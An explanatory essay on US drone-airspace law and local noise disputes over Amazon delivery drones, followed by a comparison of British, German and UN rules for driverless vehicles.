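Thomas Lee Causby raised chickens beside an airport near Greensboro, North Carolina. During the Second World War, military aircraft, including four-engine bombers, passed 83 feet above his land and 67 feet above his house as they approached the runway. The noise frightened the chickens so much that they flew into walls. About 150 died, and Causby gave up the business.

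The Court rejected the old doctrine that a landowner owns the air all the way up, which would have made every cross-country flight a trespass. But it held that a landowner must have control of the "immediate reaches" of the air above the land, and owns at least as much of that space as he or she can occupy or use. Because the military flights were low and frequent enough to interfere directly with Causby's use of the farm, the government had to pay for what it had taken.

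The Court did not set a height in feet. For airplanes, the federal minimum safe altitude gives some idea of where public airspace begins. The FAA has set no minimum for drones and says the navigable airspace extends to the ground. But the agency accepts that states may restrict drone flights in the immediate reaches of a property when the flights substantially interfere with the owner's use of it.

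One delivery drone passing at 200 feet would not meet that test. A drone flying over the same back yard every few minutes comes closer, although it is much quieter than a bomber. Since a delivery company is not the government, the homeowner would normally sue it for trespass or nuisance. Such a suit might compensate one household, but it is a slow way to set rules for a neighborhood.

### Burbank's night curfew

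In 1970 Burbank, California, banned jets from taking off from the local airport between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The ban affected only one regularly scheduled flight, on Sunday nights. In *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973), the Supreme Court struck down the curfew 5–4. The majority found that federal control of aircraft noise was too extensive to leave room for a city's police power. The justices in the majority worried that if many cities adopted curfews, airlines would crowd their flights into the remaining hours and the FAA would lose flexibility in managing traffic. The dissenters thought Congress had never clearly taken this power from cities.

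The majority left open what a city could do as the owner of an airport. That exception would not help a city where a drone company operates from a private warehouse. It might help a city that leases its own land to a drone company, because the city could ask for quiet hours in the lease.

### The Texas drone law

Texas makes it a crime to fly a drone at or below 400 feet over prisons, large sports venues, or critical infrastructure such as refineries and power plants. Another part of the law bans using a drone to photograph people or private property with intent to conduct surveillance. A reporter and two press associations challenged both parts. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for the state in October 2023 and replaced its opinion the following January. Judge Don Willett's opinion in *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw*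 (2024) rejected both the field preemption and conflict preemption claims.

Willett relied on the same 2016 FAA statement as Young, and on the agency's decision not to put a preemption clause in Part 107. Despite that statement, Young had asked whether each local rule interfered with federal goals. Willett concluded that the Texas law could not obstruct national uniformity in drone regulation because the FAA "has never pursued such goals." That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the FAA's 2023 fact sheet, in which the agency claims exclusive authority over drone safety.

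Willett also cited the fact sheet's statement that states probably may restrict flights over some critical infrastructure at lower altitudes. But the FAA said this only on the condition that drones could still cross at higher altitudes. The Texas ban goes up to 400 feet, the general ceiling for small drones, so most of them cannot legally fly above it. The law firm Wiley's *Fifth Circuit Shoots Down First Amendment and Preemption Arguments* calls the court's misreading of the fact sheet "especially problematic," and this criticism seems right. Texas had a better argument: it exempts commercial operators who follow FAA rules, so a delivery drone can cross a refinery. The rules for prisons no longer include that exemption.

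The results of the two cases are easier to reconcile than their reasoning. Newton's rules covered the whole city, while Texas restricted flights over listed sensitive sites. A judge elsewhere could accept both results by asking how much usable airspace a state or local law closes.

### Amazon in Richardson

According to Zeff's *Richardson* (2026), the city council of Richardson, a suburb of Dallas, voted 4 to 3 in June 2025 to rezone an Amazon site so that the company could deliver by drone within 7.5 miles of it. The delivery area covers about 177 square miles, most of it outside the city. Deliveries began in December, and Amazon had made more than 13,000 by early March.

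A no-fly zone over a nearby hospital sent most of the drone traffic over one neighborhood, according to the Dallas Observer's *Richardson Cracks Down on Drone Delivery Following Nuisance Noise Complaints*. In another article, the newspaper reported that drones appeared to take off or land every three to five minutes in January. On February 4, a drone hit an apartment building and fell within several feet of a sidewalk, but no one was hurt.

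Magill (2026) reports in *Amazon Prime Air Adjusts Course After Richardson Setbacks* that Amazon then agreed to have its drones climb to 225 feet instead of 200 before flying over the neighborhood, avoid a church next to the site, and sometimes leave over a commercial area. Amazon also stopped delivering to larger apartment buildings. The extra 25 feet would reduce the noise for someone directly below by about one decibel, which most people would barely notice.

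The city manager, Don Magner, told Magill that Amazon had the right to continue as long as it complied with its approvals. Zeff reported that by May the council had decided against rezoning the site because of the legal risks. Rowe (2026) reported in *Richardson residents protest loud, low-flying Amazon delivery drones* that residents were still protesting in September about noise, low flights and the lack of any regulator willing to step in.

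Another Texas city, College Station, had a similar dispute in 2024, when Amazon asked the FAA to let it increase its flights from 200 a day to 469. Fortune's *Amazon’s delivery drones are too loud for the residents* (2024) reported that the city manager measured the drones at 47 to 61 decibels and that the mayor wrote to the FAA about residents' concerns. The Star's *Amazon’s delivery drones are too loud for the residents* (2024) reported that the manager called the tests "anecdotal" and that Amazon told residents it would not renew its lease. Sixty decibels is about as loud as an office, so the complaints are probably more about repetition than about the noise of any single flight.

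The FAA's usual noise measure does not reflect repetition well. It averages noise over 24 hours, adding 10 decibels to nighttime noise, and the agency generally considers noise significant for homes when the average reaches 65 decibels. If all 469 flights passed over one house in the daytime, on the way out and back, at 61 decibels for 20 seconds each time, the household would hear drones for more than five hours a day. The average would still be only about 54 decibels. The FAA can therefore find no significant noise impact even where residents have good reason to complain. It issued a finding of no significant impact for Amazon's wider Texas plans with the *Environmental Assessment for Drone Package Delivery in Texas* (2026).

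More cities will probably face the same problem. In August 2026 Amazon announced that it would expand drone delivery to suburban areas in nearly 500 cities, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Expands Drone Deliveries, and Gets Noise Complaints* (2026), which quoted the Chicago Sun-Times. The mayor of Auburn Hills, Michigan, has already heard complaints about privacy and the noise and frequency of flights, with at least 8 to 10 drones a day passing over people's houses (CBS News' *Complaints fester over Amazon drone delivery service in Auburn Hills, Michigan*).

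### Five local rules

Suppose a city like Richardson considers five rules.

| Local rule | Probably valid? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on drone flight over the whole city | No | It closes the airspace, as Newton's rules did |
| Ban on take-off and landing in city parks | Yes | It controls the use of land |
| Zoning for a delivery hub | Yes for the location; unsettled for limits on flights | Zoning is a local power, but routes and altitudes are federal |
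| Ban on using drones to spy on people at home | Yes | It regulates filming, not flight |
| Limit on night-time noise | No if it is a flight curfew; otherwise unsettled | *Burbank* |

The citywide ban would probably fail even if the council adopted it to protect privacy. The FAA says that such a ban would very likely be invalid whatever its purpose. A Texas city could cite *McCraw* to argue otherwise, but that decision upheld limits on drone flights over particular sites, not over every home and street.

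The park rule is much safer legally, but it would not stop someone from taking off in a driveway across the road and flying over the park. The city could try to add a low-altitude limit over the park to protect visitors' privacy. The FAA considers such a limit more likely to be valid than a citywide ban because it leaves more airspace open.

The city's strongest power is zoning, which lets it decide where a drone hub may go before the company builds it. The city has less power over flights once the hub opens. If it made a permit depend on a minimum altitude of 300 feet, the FAA would treat that as a flight rule, even in a zoning document. A limit on daily flights is harder to classify, because cities often limit truck trips to a warehouse. An authorized air carrier could also challenge the limit under the Airline Deregulation Act as a rule about its routes or services.

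A written agreement might work better. The Supreme Court held in *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995) that the deregulation act does not prevent courts from enforcing an airline's own promises. A city could therefore try to put Amazon's changes into a contract while the company still needs the council's approval for a hub. One risk is that the company might later argue that the city forced the promise on it.

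The privacy law would be safest if it covered everyone who secretly films into a home, whether from a drone or a ladder. Delivery drones use cameras to navigate, so a ban on all recording from the air could shut down deliveries and raise the same conflict as a flight ban. Texas avoided much of that problem by requiring intent to conduct surveillance.

A ban on drone flights after 10 p.m. would closely resemble Burbank's curfew. The city could instead apply its ordinary noise ordinance to the hub's forklifts, generators and perhaps drones on the ground. The law is unsettled on whether the city could also count the sound of take-offs, because the FAA claims control of aircraft noise at its source too.

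### The FAA's proposal for fixed sites

In 2016 Congress told the FAA to create a process for operators of certain sites to request limits on nearby drone flights. The FAA (2026) proposed one on May 6, 2026. Applicants would have to run a permanent facility in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, chemicals or water, and meet criteria specific to that sector. They would also have to show that the restriction was necessary for safety or security, and the FAA would consider whether they had already taken reasonable steps, such as controlling access on the ground. The agency would publish each proposed restriction for at least 30 days of comment before deciding.

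According to *FAA Weighs Drone Restrictions Near Critical Infrastructure* (Ryan, 2026), a standard restriction would usually follow the property line and reach 400 feet. Operators flying under Part 107, Part 108 or several other FAA rules could still cross it if they broadcast Remote ID, notified the facility, and took the shortest practicable time. A special restriction, meant for sites with a credible threat, would last five years and require permission from both the responsible federal agency and the FAA. Neither kind would allow a facility to jam or shoot down a drone.

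The FAA estimated costs of $21 million to $31 million a year, or roughly $2,300 to $3,400 per facility, if just over 9,000 facilities obtained restrictions. It extended the comment period to August 5 at the request of the New York attorney general's office. The drone industry association AUVSI welcomed the move toward "a single national standard" but wanted to preserve access for inspection, farming and commercial flights.

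The proposal would do little for Richardson, because a residential neighborhood is not critical infrastructure. It could affect the Texas law more. If a refinery obtained a standard federal restriction, the FAA would let some drones cross the restricted airspace on stated conditions, but Texas might still prosecute the operator of such a flight if it had no commercial purpose. A court would then find it harder to say that the FAA had never sought uniform rules.

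### Bills on low airspace, and Part 108

Some members of Congress have tried to give states and cities more control over drones flying near the ground. The Drone Federalism Act, which Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced in 2017, would have preserved reasonable local limits on the time, manner and place of drone flights within 200 feet of the ground or a structure. It would also have barred the FAA from authorizing flights in that zone over private property without the owner's permission. Senator Mike Lee's Drone Integration and Zoning Act, introduced in 2019 and again in 2021, also used a 200-foot boundary. Congress passed neither bill.

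A 200-foot line would be clearer than *Causby*, but it would have odd effects. An Amazon drone at 225 feet clears a 20-foot house by 205 feet, just outside the local zone, and a 30-foot house by 195 feet, just inside it. The company could avoid most of these limits by flying slightly higher, with almost no change in the noise below. Local power over when drones fly would matter more, because every drone has to pass through the lowest 200 feet to take off. A city could use that power to close a hub at night.

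Part 108 could also clarify the law on preemption. The FAA declined in 2016 to include a preemption clause in Part 107, saying that drone cases needed individual analysis, and the Fifth Circuit later counted that decision in Texas's favor. The FAA has not yet published the final text of Part 108, so its final position on preemption is not public. Even without a preemption clause, the rule would void some local laws. For example, a city ban on flights beyond the operator's sight would prohibit what Part 108 permits, so the conflict would be clearer than it was in Newton.

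### Local control or uniform airspace

The best argument for uniform rules is that drones cross city limits quickly. At 60 miles per hour, a 7.5-mile delivery takes seven and a half minutes and may pass over several cities. If one city required drones to stay above 300 feet and the next required them to stay below 200, each drone would have to descend at the border, through the paths of other drones. Local no-fly zones also move noise elsewhere. In Richardson, the skies over the hospital became quieter, while one neighborhood got most of the flights.

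The argument for local control is that people near a drone hub bear most of the noise, while customers across a much wider area get the packages. City officials are also more likely than the FAA to know which streets are already commercial and where children play. Amazon made concessions in Richardson after pressure from the council, and they covered details that a national rule would probably miss. But the concessions were voluntary, and the protests continued.

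Uniformity matters much more for routes and altitudes than for operating hours. The *Burbank* majority feared that curfews would disrupt a national network in which a late departure in one city delays flights in others. A drone that delivers packages within 7.5 miles and returns to the same warehouse doesn't cause such delays. A city that closed the hub at 9 p.m. would inconvenience some customers, but it wouldn't make any drone change course over the next town. Congress could safely let cities set those hours, though *Burbank* probably prevents them from doing so now.

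## Britain and Germany: what a national enabling law contains

Congress has not passed a national law for driverless cars, but Germany's took effect in 2021 and Britain's Parliament passed one in 2024. Both laws specify who assesses an automated driving system (ADS) before it carries passengers and who is responsible for its errors. Neither country has a driverless passenger service yet. Several American and Chinese cities do, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), but nobody had launched one in Europe by October.

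### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorize a vehicle only if it passes a "self-driving test." To pass, the vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally without anyone watching the road in case they need to step in. Because a car might pass for city streets but not for highways in snow, each authorization must list the locations and circumstances it covers.

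The Act defines "safely" as "to an acceptably safe standard," which leaves the required level of safety mostly open. The detail will come from a statement of safety principles that the government must write. The principles must aim to ensure that authorized vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes British roads safer overall.

A vehicle can satisfy one aim and not the other. Suppose average drivers in a city have four injury crashes per million miles, careful and competent drivers have two, and a robotaxi has three. Replacing a million miles of average driving with robotaxi trips would prevent one injury crash, but the robotaxi would still be less safe than a careful and competent driver. A robotaxi with 1.5 injury crashes per million miles would be safer than that driver, but if its passengers would otherwise have taken the train, it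 would add 1.5 injury crashes to the roads for every million miles it drove.

Matching a careful driver is harder than matching the average driver, the standard in Waymo's published comparison. Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes might be large enough to meet the higher standard, but proving it would require an estimate of how often careful drivers crash, and police records don't identify careful drivers. The London committee also doubted that results from American cities would apply to London's road network.

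One objection is that a higher standard keeps out cars that would already save lives. In the first example, it would lead to one extra injury crash for every million miles that average drivers kept driving. The committee answered that the public wants more reassurance about driverless vehicles than about human drivers. That preference is a real political constraint, but it doesn't make the extra crashes less harmful.

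Neither the British Act nor the SELF DRIVE Act in Congress sets a numerical pass mark. The American bill would let each manufacturer judge its own safety case, while in Britain the government would judge it. The government can't authorize any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles, on which it consulted in 2026. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles* consultation left the details of the authorization process for later.

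### The company, the operator and the occupant

Each authorized vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity," a company with general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. It will probably be the manufacturer or the software developer. It must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to do the job.

If the vehicle doesn't need anyone ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey, detect problems and respond to them. Waymo would presumably fill both roles. For cars that run on another company's software, Uber might hold only the operator's license.

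Splitting the roles could lead to disputes. Under the British Act, the self-driving entity normally faces the penalty for a traffic violation, but not if the operator's breach of its license requirements "wholly caused" it. In Austin, a Waymo passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. If the software had come from one company and the remote worker from a separate operator, the software company would have blamed the worker. The operator could have replied that the software should have recognized a school bus without asking.

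The Act also protects the person in the driver's seat of a car that may need a human to take over. While the system is driving, prosecutors can't charge this "user-in-charge" with an offense arising from how the car drives, such as speeding. The protection doesn't cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk or unlicensed user-in-charge could still face charges. It ends if the car asks the person to take over and the allotted time runs out. These rules matter mostly for privately owned Level 3 cars, since a robotaxi passenger is not expected to drive.

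### Suspension, investigation and advertising

The British government can suspend an authorization over a single traffic violation. It may also suspend one on suspicion while it investigates, and the suspension can take effect as soon as the company gets notice. Texas, by contrast, must first give the company time to correct the problem.

The government could also narrow an authorization instead of suspending it, for instance by removing streets near schools from the approved locations. The Austin school district wanted a similar limit but had no way to get one. A British council couldn't impose one either, but the government may require councils and the police to report incidents to it.

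Under the Act, a company that fails to provide required safety information commits a crime, and so do managers who consent to the failure. The managers face up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then kills or seriously injures someone. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports after the woman was injured, so the heavier penalty would have applied only if another of its cars had later killed or seriously injured someone in the same way.

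Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find the causes, not to assign blame. They may examine events that could have caused damage but did not, which would include a car passing a school bus without hitting anyone. They can demand documents, enter premises and interview witnesses before the police do.

Two offenses cover advertising. The government may reserve certain words or symbols for authorized vehicles, and a business that uses them to sell other vehicles to the public commits a crime. The second offense covers any marketing likely to confuse people about whether an unauthorized vehicle can safely and legally drive itself. Both carry up to two years in prison. These offenses could discourage the overreliance on Level 2 systems that the National Transportation Safety Board found in two fatal crashes.

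Very little of this was in force by mid-June 2026. The rules on authorization, operator licenses, immunity and inspectors had not taken effect, and the government had only limited powers to prepare the advertising rules. The government plans to introduce the full regulations in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

### A paid ride in London

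The part of the Act on passenger permits came into force early, on May 15, 2026, so that companies could start small pilots. A permit doesn't depend on the self-driving test, and it exempts the service from taxi, private hire and bus law.

A company that wanted to charge for rides in 50 driverless cars in north London would apply to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, a national body, for a permit specifying the area, the vehicles, the period and any conditions. The government would have to consult the traffic authorities and emergency services that the cars were likely to affect substantially. It would also need the consent of Transport for London, which licenses the city's taxis. A pilot permit would last about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026).

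TfL can veto the service, which gives London more power over robotaxis than San Francisco has. But if TfL doesn't answer within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, the Act treats it as having consented.

Nobody had used this route by September, and no company had completed the first stage of the driverless permit process in London. Uber and the British developer Wayve began charging for rides on September 3, but under ordinary private hire licenses. A licensed driver must sit at the wheel and remains legally responsible throughout the trip, even while software is driving (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

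Kersley (2026) reports in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* that the service started with 12 cars, in a city where Uber has 45,000 other licensed drivers. By late September, TfL had cleared modifications for trials of up to 15. The government had promised robotaxis by the spring of 2026. Anonymous sources blamed the delay on TfL's failure to produce its guidelines on consent, while Kersley also points to internal disputes at TfL, the limits of the technology and a political struggle at City Hall. The Act supports Kersley's broader explanation, since it gives TfL only six weeks to respond once the government asks for its consent.

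In April, TfL warned that no current autonomous vehicle met its licensing standards for carrying passengers (Stonham, 2026, *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London*). The London Assembly committee wants TfL, rather than the government, to issue and withdraw the permits and to set limits on fleet size. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, is also lobbying for more power over automated vehicles and has raised the possibility of a cap. The Department for Transport (2026) told the Assembly that it had no plans to change the roles but would keep them under review.

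### Germany: a federal vehicle approval and a state decision on roads

Germany's law on autonomous driving took effect on July 28, 2021, and a detailed ordinance followed on July 1, 2022. The German government's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice* described Germany as the first country to permit self-driving vehicles in regular operation nationwide.

A federal agency, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), approves the vehicle. The law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* explains that lawmakers made this a national decision so that it would be uniform and predictable. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) contrasts the system with one in which each state grants different exemptions.

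To drive in Germany, the vehicle needs an approved operating area as well as KBA approval. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, defines the area, and the authority responsible under state law must approve it. According to Ashurst, another law firm, the ordinance sets no maximum size for the area, and the authority may attach conditions. The law doesn't cover private owners who want to read while their car drives.

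Germany is a federation of 16 states. Under its national law, a state decides which roads are suitable as part of a single procedure, but it doesn't run its own approval process for the vehicle. In the United States, no federal agency approves the ADS, so California's permits have to cover both the car's driving and its use of the roads.

Each vehicle also needs a technical supervisor, a person who oversees it from elsewhere but does not steer it. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, quoted by Fischer (2025), covers cases where a vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a van blocking a narrow street. The vehicle must first bring itself to a minimal-risk state, such as a safe stop, and then propose possible maneuvers to the supervisor. If the supervisor approves one, the vehicle carries it out itself.

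Waymo's remote workers do a similar job, but German law requires the role and defines its duties. That makes it clearer who is responsible, although a German supervisor could give a wrong answer as easily as the worker in Michigan did. A person hit by the vehicle would not have to prove that the supervisor was careless, because German law makes a vehicle's keeper liable for the injuries it causes, regardless of fault.

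To run 50 driverless minibuses in Hamburg, which is both a city and a state, a company would need a KBA-approved model, Hamburg's approval of the operating area, registered vehicles and technical supervisors. It would also need a license under Germany's separate passenger transport law. If it later extended the service into neighboring Lower Saxony, it could keep the same vehicle approval but would probably have to deal with that state's authority too.

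German companies complain about the regional step. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the digital industry association Bitkom asked for a simpler procedure for enlarging an existing area and for binding guidance to make the states' decisions more consistent. It wants to move the decision to a central body such as the KBA in the medium term, and eventually wants approvals harmonized across the European Union.

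Making it simpler to enlarge an approved operating area seems easy to justify when the new streets resemble the old ones. Moving the whole decision to the KBA is harder to defend, because an agency that is good at evaluating vehicles won't necessarily know which junction floods or where ambulances leave a hospital. London, by contrast, is asking for powers that the national government holds.

| | Britain | Germany | United States |
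|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the ADS before use? | The transport secretary, once the rules start | The KBA | No federal agency; some states require permits |
| Who decides where it may run? | The government, with local consent for taxi-like services | The authority responsible under state law | The states |
| Who must oversee a driverless trip? | A licensed operator, once the rules start | A technical supervisor | No general federal rule |
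| When did the national law pass or take effect? | Passed in 2024, mostly not in force | In force since 2021 | No such law |
| Driverless passenger service in October 2026? | No | No | Yes |

### The United Nations regulation

Governments have also worked on common technical rules for ADS, which could spare manufacturers from proving the same thing differently in each country. On June 24, 2026, after about five years of preparation, the United Nations forum WP.29 announced that it had approved a global technical regulation. The regulation is meant to harmonize what an ADS must be able to do and how authorities assess it. According to Covington, the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, Canada and Britain all supported it. The forum also amended about 90 other UN regulations to deal with driverless vehicles, which is similar to NHTSA's work on pedals and wipers but on a larger scale.

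The vote doesn't bind American manufacturers because they certify their vehicles to NHTSA's own standards. Under the 1998 agreement that governs global technical regulations, a country that votes for one must submit it to its domestic rulemaking process but may decide not to adopt it. In the United States, adoption would require a new NHTSA rule. The agency welcomed the approval in a brief statement but announced no specific plans. It had asked for comments on the draft in January and received more than 60, most of them supportive.

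NHTSA might also have to rewrite parts of the regulation, because the Safety Act requires objective standards. The agency could use a repeatable braking test more easily than a method that depends on an assessor's opinion of a company's safety work. Even so, the regulation gives NHTSA an internationally agreed starting point for its planned standard on driving competence. A manufacturer that sells in several countries would have good reason to want that standard to match the regulation.

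### Did early laws bring early robotaxis?

Germany's national enabling law took effect more than five years ago, but the country has no driverless passenger service. In the United States, Waymo alone has grown to thousands of robotaxis in 14 cities without such a law. So far, this evidence is against the argument, often made by supporters of national legislation, that countries with clear laws will get the technology first.

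Britain is a weaker test than Germany because most of its law is not yet in force. Its experience mainly shows how long implementation takes. When the Act passed in May 2024, the Department for Transport said self-driving vehicles could be on British roads by 2026. Two years passed before companies could apply for a passenger permit. Germany completed its framework in 2022, so missing regulations can't explain its lack of robotaxis.

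Much of the US law that allowed driverless cars came from states such as Texas and Arizona. New York, which still requires a driver, has no driverless service. Legal permission therefore matters a great deal, but it doesn't have to come from a national statute, and it doesn't guarantee that a company will be ready to use it.

Other differences between the countries probably matter more than the date of a law. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla are American companies that tested and launched close to home, and their parent companies or investors could cover years of losses. Three countries are also too few to isolate the effect of legislation, and Germany might have made even less progress without its law.

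A law called "enabling" can also be quite restrictive. The German law requires advance approval of the vehicle and the operating area, and the British Act will require authorization, an operator's license and, for a passenger service, a permit. American self-certification requires no such federal approval, which probably helped Waymo expand quickly. It also meant that nobody outside the company had to check the August 2025 software release that sent its cars past stopped school buses. Government testing of every major update might have caught that error before the software reached the road, but it would also have delayed the fix.
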